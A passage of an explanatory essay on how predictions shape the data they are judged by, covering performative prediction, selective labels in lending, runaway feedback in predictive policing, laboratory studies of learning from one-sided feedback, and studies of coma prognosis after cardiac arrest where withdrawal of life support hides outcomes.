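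That number is the patient's risk with the amount of help that a 27% forecast triggers. It differs from the untreated risk and is higher than the 20% achieved under the first model, so the patient is worse off. If the risk responds more strongly to the score, the forecasts end up swinging between two values instead of settling.

The theorem assumes that each model fits its data perfectly, that every round uses a fresh group of patients from the same population, and that analysts ignore older records. It also assumes that patients with higher scores always get more help and that more help always lowers risk. A hospital that records which patients its nurses visited could include those visits in the next model and avoid some of the error.

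*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) reports a similar problem in real child-welfare records. It compares a model trained on recorded outcomes with one designed to estimate the risk if nobody investigates. The first model underestimated the risk for cases that had received effective help. It even rated more cases as high-risk among the calls that social workers had screened out than in any other group. The second model agreed better with the social workers' assessments. This agreement doesn't prove the second model right, but social workers are unlikely to have consistently dismissed the most dangerous calls.

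### Stable models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts both kinds of feedback into one framework. Data(M) is the set of records that result when officials use model M, and Error(M, Data(N)) is M's average error on the records that result when officials use model N.

- A model S is *stable* if no model has a lower error on Data(S) than S itself.
- A model O is *optimal* if Error(O, Data(O)) is at most Error(M, Data(M)) for every other model M.

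A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. An analyst can check stability using only the data from that one model, but establishing optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stress that in general neither property implies the other.

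The cancer centre's retrained model is stable, but patients are dying because of it. The model is also optimal if the centre measures error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the fast group, 80% die without radiotherapy and 60% die with it. Deaths are easier to predict at the higher rate, so the average squared error is 0.16 without radiotherapy and at least 0.24 with it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that in this framework the error measure is used both to reward accurate predictions and to encourage good outcomes. A centre that wants fewer deaths would have to include deaths in the measure.

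Stable models aren't always the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2.5 points. A second coin mirrors it, with a 30% chance of heads after a neutral forecast, and the model has to treat the two symmetrically. The stable model forecasts about 77% for the first coin, which matches how often it then lands heads. The optimal model forecasts 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they make the coins more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model.

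Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a person is certain to offend if left free, and an agency detains anyone with a forecast of 50% or more and records detainees as having committed no offence. After a high forecast, the agency detains the person and records no offence, so the next model forecasts 0%. The person then goes free and offends, so the model after that forecasts 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal forecast is exactly 50%, even though it always leads to detention and so never matches the recorded outcome.

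"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges on a stable model under three conditions. A small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data, the error measure must change smoothly, and it must curve steeply enough around its minimum to outweigh the shifts in the data. If any of these fails, retraining may never converge. A strict cut-off threatens the first condition, because a small change in the model can move a person's forecast from 49% to 51% and get them jailed.

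When the data respond weakly to the model and the error measure is well behaved, stable and optimal models lie close together. In other cases, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, the two can be far apart. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic framework also assumes the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. This assumption fits arrest records and credit histories poorly, because they build up over years.

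### Retraining on accepted applicants

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the agency sees everyone's outcome after each round, but a lender does not see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a toy population in which every applicant would repay. Their example shows how badly retraining can go wrong when the outcomes of refused applicants are missing, even if nobody reacts to the model.

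Type x = 1 makes up a tenth of applicants and type x = −1 the rest. The model has a single setting, θ, which ranges from 0 to B. An applicant's score is θx, the forecast chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. Raising θ raises the forecast for x = 1 but lowers it for the more common type, so the best setting is θ = 0, which gives everyone a forecast of 50%.

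If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the first type, and retraining on those customers pushes θ to the maximum. The table shows the result when B is 3, using log loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| | θ = 0, the best model | θ = 3, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the accepted type | 50% | 95% |
| Forecast for the rejected type | 50% | 5% |
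| Average loss, accepted type only | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.69 | 2.75 |

The lender's records show an error close to zero, while the error over all applicants has quadrupled. Retraining again changes nothing, so the model also looks stable. A fairness audit can fail similarly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that if an auditor uses only data on accepted applicants to compare how often good applicants from two groups get accepted, the auditor will always measure a gap of zero.

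The example shows how badly retraining can fail, and real cases may be milder. A lender that started at θ = 0 would have accepted everyone and kept the right model. A model with a separate setting for each type could raise one type's forecast without lowering the other's, though it would still have no repayment records for the rejected type.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining, in which the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. The lender then trains the model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for rejected applicants, on a slightly exaggerated version of the worst case within those limits. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a cap on how much one round of cautious retraining can differ from a round with complete data. For a standard kind of model, the cap is proportional to the share of applicants rejected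 multiplied by the average gap between their upper and lower limits. If retraining with complete data would have led to a single stable model, cautious retraining stays within a fixed distance of that model, though it may never settle.

Limits of 0% and 100% are always valid. In the toy population, they are enough to bring θ down to about 0.1, with forecasts of 53% and 47%. This is very close to the best model. But 47% is still below the cut-off, so the lender would keep refusing nine-tenths of its applicants, even though all of those refused would have repaid.

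Narrower limits require knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants with a credit score of 650 repay, and the rate can change by at most one percentage point for every five points of score. Then between 70% and 90% of applicants with a score of 600 would repay. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants per round, the method was given the correct rate of change. After 400 rounds, the lower and upper limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%, and the method came closer to the full-information model than any alternative tested.

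Getting the rate of change wrong by half in either direction barely affected the model's error in that simulation. But a lender with a strict cut-off can't work out the rate from accepted applicants, because repayment might drop sharply just below the cut-off. In one further test, the rate was estimated from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to model the feedback between patrols and recorded crime. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in area A or B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the one officer patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols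 to match its share of crime.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. The first four days might go like this.

| Day | Chance that the officer goes to A | Where the officer goes | Crime found? | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 64% | A | Yes | 8, 4 |
| 4 | 67% | B | Yes | 8, 5 |

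B can gain a ball only on days when the officer goes there. Over time A's share settles at a random value, and nothing moves it towards the correct 50%. Over many repetitions, that value averages 60%, because that was A's starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

Unequal crime rates make the result more extreme. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols. Even if A starts with 90% of the balls, 1,000 visits would produce about 90 new records for A and 11 for B. B's share of the new records is 10.9%, slightly more than its 10% share of the old ones, so its overall share keeps slowly rising.

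This takeover would be very slow. In this urn, the ratio of B's balls to A's grows with the eleventh root of B's total, so moving from an even split to nine to one would require B's records to multiply about 30 billion times. The takeover is much faster if the areas differ more or the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues could not solve the version that discards records mathematically, so they simulated it with estimates of drug crime in Oakland. Within 1,000 simulated days, the area that should have had 57% of the patrols was getting all of them.

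Residents' reports reduce the problem, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose A's crime rate is 10% and the other area's is 20%, and the system gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. A has a third of the crime and eventually gets 27% of the patrols. With discoveries alone, it would eventually get none. If the rates are 10% and 11%, A gets 46% of the patrols instead of the correct 48%. Runaway feedback is therefore a greater danger for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for those that victims usually report.

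Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback by withholding some of the officers' discoveries from the forecasting software. The chance of withholding a record equals its area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the 1,000 visits above produce 90 records for A and 11 for B. The software receives a tenth of A's records, or 9, and nine-tenths of B's, or 9.9. These are in the same ratio as the crime rates, 10 to 11. In the paper's year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio with this filter, but varied wildly from run to run without it.

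Discarding records works much like weighting released defendants, and it likewise fails for an area that officers never patrol. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers stop and search more people per visit in A than in B, they will record more crime in A even if the two areas are identical. The filter corrects only for the number of visits, so that difference would remain in the forecasts.

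## Laboratory experiments on learning from one-sided feedback

Like retrained models, judges and police officers learn from their own past decisions, and their experience has the same gaps. A security agency that claims success for a useless scoring system could therefore sincerely believe that it works. Psychologists and economists have studied how people learn when some outcomes are missing, usually by paying volunteers small sums and controlling which results they see.

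### How a bad judge becomes confident

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people trust their own judgement so much when studies had found that clinicians' judgement often predicted little or nothing. Their answer, summarised in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), was that an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never how the rejected applicants would have performed, and that being hired can also make people better at the job.

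Suppose 60 of 100 applicants would do a job well, and a manager who can't tell them apart hires 20. About 12 of the 20 would do well without training. The firm trains all of them, and half of the other eight improve enough to succeed. The manager now has 16 successes in 20 despite having no skill at choosing people. Another 48 good applicants are among the 80 rejected, but the manager never hears about them.

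*Why don't they learn?*, a commentary on hiring research, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct. On that assumption, the manager in the example would count 96 right decisions out of 100.

Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process. They varied the quality of the judgement, the share of good candidates, the share accepted and the effect of acceptance, and found that people could become overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. They calculated these results from the model and did not study real managers. Another possible explanation for misplaced confidence is "sensemaking", the tendency to find a coherent story in whatever a candidate says, which Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) studied in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*.

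Officials who run a detention system get similar encouragement from the outcomes of the people they left free. At the invented agency, 99.8% of those people committed no violent offence, so the staff would seem to have been right about nearly all of them.

Einhorn and Hogarth's best-known example is a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, so he gives them good service and the others poor service. Suppose every customer would tip 20% after good service and 10% after poor service. The customers he picked will then tip twice as much as the others, even if he picked them at random. His prediction is self-fulfilling, and each evening's tips make him more confident in his judgment.

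The waiter could test his judgement by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. If his judgement is good, this will cost him money, so he may prefer not to know. An agency that tested its flags in the same way would have to release people it considers dangerous, which is a much stronger reason to avoid the test.

### Trusting strangers

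In 2010 the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether missing outcomes could explain why people are too cynical about strangers. Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary of the experiment, gives the main figures. Each of 120 participants had €7.50 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger shown in a short video. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger either returned half or kept everything. Handing over the money paid off on average if more than half of the strangers would share.

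Participants watched 56 videos. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, describe three versions of the task:

- Some participants never learned what any stranger had decided.
- Some learned it only when they had handed over the money.
- Some learned it every time.

Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did. Those who got feedback every time raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money in 70% of cases. Full feedback shrank the bias but left the estimate nine points too low, although Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias "vanished". In the other two groups, participants did not realise they had been too suspicious. Participants underestimated the strangers whether or not they were paid for accurate estimates.

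One possible reason feedback on trusted strangers didn't help more is that participants could credit good results to their own skill at reading faces. Suppose a participant expected 52% of the 56 strangers to share, trusted 28 of them, and saw 22 of those 28 share. The participant could conclude that strangers in general are more honest than expected, but could also keep the 52% estimate by assuming that only about 7 of the 28 distrusted strangers would have shared. The true number would be about 23 if the participant had no skill at choosing, but nothing the participant saw would contradict the lower figure.

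Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another explanation, that people underestimate others to avoid costly mistakes. This could account for the low initial estimates, but it explains less well why full feedback raised them. That increase suggests that missing outcomes were at least part of the problem.

The underestimate is well replicated. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that it appeared in the United States and Europe, among students and non-students, and among children aged eight to ten. In 51 seminars for senior executives of an international bank, every group underestimated how many people would share, by at least 15%. The seminars didn't test whether one-sided feedback sustains this initial cynicism.

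### Filling in the missing outcomes

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), however, found in *Constructivist Coding* that people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They proposed that when people don't see an outcome, they fill in the one they think most likely and remember the case as having had that outcome. Three further experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported this explanation.

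Filling in missing outcomes can be a sensible way to learn. Suppose a recruiter hires 10 of 20 applicants, 8 of the 10 do well, and the recruiter wants to know what share of all 20 were good.

| How the recruiter estimates it | Estimate | Truth if 2 of the 10 rejected were good | Truth if 8 of the 10 rejected were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the people hired | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Assume everyone rejected was bad | 40% | 50% | 80% |

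If the recruiter is good at choosing, assuming that the rejected applicants were bad gives an estimate close to the truth, while counting only the people hired makes applicants look far too good. If the recruiter has no skill, the same assumption counts 8 good applicants as bad. The assumed outcomes always match the recruiter's judgement because they are based on it.

This may explain why Elwin and colleagues' participants did well while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's stayed cynical. People with a reasonable idea of how a task works will mostly fill in the right answers, but those who start out too suspicious will fill in betrayals that would never have happened.

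Individuals also differ in how they handle missing outcomes. In three later experiments on learning from biased samples, many participants behaved as though they filled in the missing outcomes, but almost as many behaved in line with a statistical model that corrects for the selection. Participants tended somewhat to use the same approach across tasks. An agency might therefore employ some officers who allow for the missing cases and others who don't, without knowing which are which.

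### When someone else has already selected the cases

Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, tested whether people can correct for a biased sample when they have all the data they need. They recruited 134 people at New York University's laboratory and paid them about $18 on average. In each of 100 rounds, a participant recommended either a risky project, which paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, or a safe one with a known payoff. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants learned the risky project's quality only if the majority chose it.

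The risky project was good a quarter of the time, but participants did not know this. For 68 of them, the computers recommended projects at random, so the results they saw were a fair sample. For the other 66, the computers recommended the risky project every time it was good and a third of the time it was bad. In 36 typical rounds, the second group would face the following:

| The computers' recommendations | Risky project is good | Risky project is bad |
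|---|---|---|
| Both recommend it | 9 | 3 |
| They disagree | 0 | 12 |
| Both recommend the safe project | 0 | 12 |

The participant's vote matters only in the 12 rounds where the computers disagree, and the risky project is bad in all 12, so the best strategy is never to recommend it. But someone who recommends it in half of those rounds will see 9 good projects and 9 bad ones, and may conclude that it has a 50% chance of being good. Someone who never recommends it will see 9 good and 3 bad, so it will look even better to them.

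Participants could have worked this out, because the screen showed the full history, including both computers' votes. Almost none did.

| | Computers guess at random | Computers are informed |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good risky projects | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Share good among those participants saw | 24.9% | 56.1% |
| Participants' average estimate | 30.6% | 48.4% |

Esponda and Vespa asked participants how likely the risky project was to be good in rounds where their own vote decided the outcome. The correct answer was zero, but the average answer in the second group was 44.6%. Only three people in that group explained the best strategy correctly. More practice would probably not have helped much, since about four-fifths of participants had settled on a fixed strategy by round 90.

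Even so, participants took fewer risks than they would have if they had taken the sample at face value. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their own vote had been decisive as to other rounds. This reduced the bias, because any project whose quality was revealed in those rounds was bad, but it was far from enough to correct it.

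Esponda and Vespa's participants made the opposite error from those in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust experiment. They were too optimistic because they assumed that the projects they didn't see were much like the ones they did, whereas the participants in the trust experiment assumed that the strangers they had distrusted were less trustworthy than they were. A judge who saw that released defendants mostly behave well and assumed the same of the others would release too many, while one who was too pessimistic about the others would detain too many.

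The results may differ because of who did the selecting. In the trust game, participants had rejected the strangers themselves and so had a reason to think badly of them, while in the other experiment computers had done much of the selecting. An officer who believes in a risk score also has a reason to think that the people it flags are dangerous, so excessive detention seems the more likely mistake. This is a guess that neither experiment tested.

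### Feedback, warnings and an algorithm's advice

Showing people every outcome made a large difference in the trust experiment, but an agency can't show its officers what detained people would have done if released. It could more easily explain how the sample arises. Esponda and Vespa gave their participants no such explanation, and they note that people do better when they know the underlying odds. In some earlier experiments where participants knew the odds, nearly half learned to allow for selection.

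Neumann et al. (2021) tested a brief lesson on a related problem, predicting how well people will perform. The lesson led decision-makers to use a statistical rule more and improved their predictions, but only temporarily. Einhorn and Hogarth had already noted that most attempts to make people look for evidence against their beliefs had failed. A single training session is therefore unlikely to correct officers' misplaced confidence, although a lesson specifically about missing outcomes might work better.

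An algorithm's score could change whom admissions officers select, and so what they learn, but only if they follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment with a sample of 19,545 during a real admissions cycle at a selective American college. Officers saw a score beside each application, and the researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models had produced it. The officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. Similarly, Allegheny County's screeners did not make much worse decisions when shown faulty scores.

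This is good evidence that professionals don't always defer to a score, but it covers what officers decided, not what they came to believe about the applicants they rejected. Admissions officers also had a whole application to read, while the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names had little other information.

### From volunteers to officials

In laboratory experiments, researchers can establish what caused a belief because they know the outcomes that participants don't see. This allowed Fetchenhauer and Dunning to show that their participants were wrong. Nobody can yet do the same for an officer who thinks a detention system has been shown to work.

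The size of the effect outside the laboratory is harder to estimate. List (2026) argues that people who enter experiments are a selected sample, and that this can bias a typical study as seriously as failing to assign treatments at random. List recommends natural field experiments, in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are taking part. Students also differ from officials in age and experience, and a judge who has handled thousands of cases may know things about defendants that a volunteer can't learn from a short video.

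Small stakes are another reason for caution. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, a participant who ignored the bias could still earn about 94% of the best possible payoff, so thinking harder brought little reward. But Einhorn and Hogarth cite studies in which higher payments did not reliably reduce overconfidence, and clinicians predict poorly even when a patient's health depends on it. Einhorn and Hogarth accept that incentives matter, but people can't respond to an incentive to correct a mistake they don't know they are making.

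In some ways, learning is easier in the laboratory than at work. Esponda and Vespa's participants got immediate results, faced the same problem 100 times and could look back at every round. An official may wait months for an outcome while the law, the population and the scoring system all change. Einhorn and Hogarth add that people outside the laboratory often don't know there is anything to learn.

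Institutions can do things that the volunteers could not, such as keeping complete records, paying outsiders to check them, or reopening old cases, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. But they can also make the problem worse, because an official who discovers that a system has jailed hundreds of harmless people may lose their career. Volunteers who discovered a mistake lost a few euros at most, so the experiments can't show how many officials would look for such mistakes if they had the chance.

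## Hospital studies of predictions followed by withdrawal of life support

In their experiments, psychologists knew the outcomes that the volunteers could not see. When patients die after doctors withdraw life support, nobody knows what would have happened if it had continued, but researchers can estimate this in several ways. The best-measured case is coma after cardiac arrest.

When the heart stops, the brain runs short of oxygen, and many patients are still unconscious after doctors restart the heart. Over the next few days, doctors look for signs of severe brain damage, such as pupils that don't react to light, very little electrical activity in the brain on an electroencephalogram (EEG), or a protein in the blood that damaged nerve cells release. If the signs are bad, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the hospital records a poor outcome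 that agrees with the tests.

*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) describes one intensive care unit where doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients after such tests. Sixty-eight died in hospital, and the other was transferred. The forecasts would look almost perfect in an audit, no matter how many of the 68 could have recovered. *Burying our mistakes* (2020) reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support.

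Acting on a flag here means stopping treatment. The missing "untreated outcome" is therefore, confusingly, what would have happened if treatment had continued.

### Models that score alike on known outcomes

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients treated at one American hospital after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022.

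| What happened | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regained consciousness and left hospital alive | 726 | 29.1% |
| Left hospital unresponsive, or became brain-dead | 342 | 13.7% |
| Died after doctors withdrew support, expecting a poor neurological outcome | 867 | 34.7% |
| Died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest before the brain's recovery was clear | 562 | 22.5% |

Nobody knows whether the 1,429 patients in the last two rows would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive.

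The researchers then trained models that used nine early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and depth of coma, to predict recovery. They trained some only on the patients with known outcomes, and others also on the experts' estimates for the rest. The table compares three versions of the same neural network, starting with how well each ranked the patients (the AUC).

| What the model learned from | AUC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
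|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Known outcomes and, moderately, the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Known outcomes and, strongly, the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models had similar AUCs, but the first model's forecasts for patients whose outcomes were unknown differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. The third model nearly matched the experts, but it did so by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including many patients who had recovered. Its squared error on known outcomes was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every patient a 50% chance.

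The first model is so optimistic because 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a slightly different selection of patients from the same registry. In the deepest category of coma, where patients have lost brainstem reflexes, 63 of the 300 patients with known outcomes (21%) recovered. Another 951 had an unknown outcome. If they would have recovered just as often, the rate for the whole category is 21%. If none of them would have, it is 5%. A model trained only on known outcomes learns the 21% rate. Researchers have traditionally counted every death after withdrawal of life support as a poor outcome, which gives 5%.

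Agreement with the experts is also a weak test of a model. Shen and colleagues trained some models on the assumption that none of the 1,429 patients would have recovered. With each of three standard methods, these models came closer to the experts than models trained on the experts' average estimates. With one method, the gap was 0.140, compared with 0.164 for the model trained on the experts' estimates. Most of those estimates were close to zero, so a model can get near them by predicting hardly any recoveries. The model that followed the experts most strongly also gave very low chances of recovery to patients whom every expert had thought might recover.

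### What the experts thought

Elmer and colleagues made the estimates. Without assumptions about the patients whose outcomes are unknown, the share of their 2,391 patients who could have recovered is anywhere from 26% to 86%. To narrow this range, they recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Groups of three or four met by video to review each patient's history, brain scans and EEGs, and could ask for more details from the hospital record. Each expert then independently chose one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of recovery, from zero to more than 50%. The reviews took the experts 1,032 hours.

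| Chance of recovery | All experts put it lower | Experts disagreed | All experts put it at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The paper's main finding is that in 913 cases (64%), at least one expert gave the patient a 1% or better chance of recovery. The 64% includes patients with very small estimated chances, so it is not an estimate of how many could have been saved. For the 1,228 patients whom every expert put below 10%, the highest chances consistent with the table imply only about 53 recoveries. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the other 203 patients, whom at least one expert gave a 10% chance or more.

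Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened if life support had continued. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more certain than it was. They had learned to judge such cases without this feedback, like the manager in Einhorn and Hogarth's example who never hears how the rejected applicants would have done. An expert who has seen hundreds of patients die after withdrawal may think the patients' prognosis was worse than it was, and asking 38 such experts would not remove an error they all share.

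To check the experts' estimates, Elmer and colleagues showed them 34 cases again at least a year later. The experts usually chose the same range, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and no expert gave any of them a chance of recovery of 25% or lower. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the experts saw information up to the day these patients left hospital, by which time there was probably plenty of evidence of recovery. The files of patients who died after early withdrawal of life support end much sooner.

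Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outside experts did. They may have been defending their colleagues' decisions, or they may have understood the cases better, and we can't tell which from the estimates.

### Comparing similar patients

Another approach is to compare patients whose doctors withdrew support with otherwise similar patients whose doctors continued treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this across countries in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They compared 497 patients from two international trials, whose doctors had withdrawn support more than 72 hours after the arrest, with patients from South Korean and Italian studies in which doctors rarely or never withdrew support.

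The researchers paired patients who had the same number of bad signs listed in a European guideline and who seemed equally likely to have life support withdrawn, based on factors such as age and how long the heart had stopped. A good recovery meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

| Matched patients | Pairs | Good recovery, support withdrawn | Good recovery, support continued | Survived with severe disability, support continued |
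|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs, South Korea | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more bad signs, Italy | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of bad signs, South Korea | 298 | 1 | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of bad signs, Italy | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

No patients with at least two bad signs made a good recovery with continued treatment, although some survived with severe disabilities. Among matched patients with fewer than two bad signs, the rates of good recovery work out to 37% for the 148 Koreans and 46% for the 94 Italians. The paper's abstract gives 18% to 26% for this group, but those percentages are for all the matched patients, including 150 Koreans and 72 Italians with two or more bad signs, none of whom made a good recovery.

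These rates may be too high. The matching did not account for how long patients had stayed unconscious. In the trials, half of the withdrawals happened after 143 hours, or about six days, so a patient still in a coma on the sixth day could have been paired with someone who woke on the fourth. The trial doctors may also have noticed things that were not recorded. Many patients had no match, especially those who seemed most likely to have support withdrawn.

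Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the effect on overall recovery rates is small. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the full groups, including those whose support was withdrawn, 31% to 32% made a good recovery in both the trials and the Korean and Italian studies. Some deaths may still have been avoidable. The researchers estimate that about 18% of the patients whose support was withdrawn, or about 90 people, could have made a good recovery. That is only 3% of the 2,768 trial patients, and a small difference in the quality of care could hide a gap of that size.

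Guidelines discourage withdrawing life support in the first three days after cardiac arrest. In *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) used a registry of 2,688 patients from 24 hospitals to match patients whose doctors withdrew support that early with similar patients who received ongoing care. They concluded that early withdrawal may cause additional deaths.

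### Brain injuries

Matched studies of severe head injuries support similar conclusions. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of brain injuries at 18 American trauma centres. According to HealthDay's *Survival Possible for Some With TBI for Whom Treatment Was Withdrawn* (2024), the results suggest that a substantial proportion of the patients who died after withdrawal could have survived and regained at least partial independence.

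Recovery from a head injury can also take longer than many studies last. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a matched study at a Pittsburgh hospital that followed patients for two years. More than a third of the patients fully dependent three months after the injury later became at least partly independent. The lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, notes that patients who recover well often can't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, while doctors often withdraw life support within three days.

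Patients who die after withdrawal of life support are hard to match with similar patients. *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Healy, Edlow and Bodien, 2025) compares 90 such patients from the TRACK-TBI study with 1,302 other intensive-care patients from the same study. The 90 were 17 years older on average and three times as likely to have had surgeons remove part of their skull to relieve pressure.

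Healy and colleagues also used simulated patients to test three ways of handling the missing outcomes. In every simulation, 27.5% of patients would have had a good outcome if everyone's treatment had continued. The table shows what each method estimated.

| Whose support doctors withdrew | Leave those patients out | Count them all as poor outcomes | Weight the remaining patients |
|---|---|---|---|
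| Patients chosen at random | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would have done badly | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Patients with certain recorded features | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Patients with certain recorded and unrecorded features | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

Each method gives the correct answer in only some rows, and researchers can't tell from the records which row matches their situation. If doctors have been perfect judges, for example, counting every death as a poor outcome gives the correct answer, and weighting makes recovery look too common. In the last row, which is probably the most realistic, weighting misses by less than a percentage point, but only because the simulation included a single unrecorded feature of modest importance. The error could be much larger if doctors relied heavily on something the data omit, and matching has the same weakness.

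### Testing the signs where withdrawal is rare

In countries where doctors seldom withdraw life support, researchers can test whether a sign predicts a poor outcome by waiting to see if patients who have it recover. They don't need to find a perfect match for each patient who died elsewhere.

European guidelines treat two or more bad signs together as strong evidence of a poor outcome, and the results support this. Before matching, Lagebrant and colleagues had 326 Korean and 87 Italian patients with two or more bad signs, and none made a good recovery. If the true rate of good recovery were 1%, the chance of seeing none among 413 patients would be less than 2%. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) had already tested the European method on Korean patients. According to a later German study, both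 this paper and the original Italian study found that no patient with a good recovery had shown any of the recommended pairs of bad signs. But these two studies drew on the same groups of patients as Lagebrant and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the result.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), the German study, followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. After a year, 33 had made a good recovery.

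Waiting made the signs more reliable. In the first week, 15 patients had two or more bad signs, and one of them later recovered. That patient had no bad signs by the second week. Sixteen patients had two or more bad signs on their latest tests within 14 days, and none of them recovered. Among patients who recovered, 18% had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes on their first test in that period, compared with 3% on their last. But with only 16 patients, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of seeing no recoveries even if one in ten such patients could recover.

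Goetze and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks, but examined their test results separately. On average, their results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care. A model trained on the 101 included patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. One of the other three, a 36-year-old, had a predicted chance of only 20%. The researchers think serious illness outside the brain probably explains the decisions in those three cases. Their analysis suggests that doctors mostly withdrew support from patients with very bad signs, but it can't show that all of those patients would have done badly.

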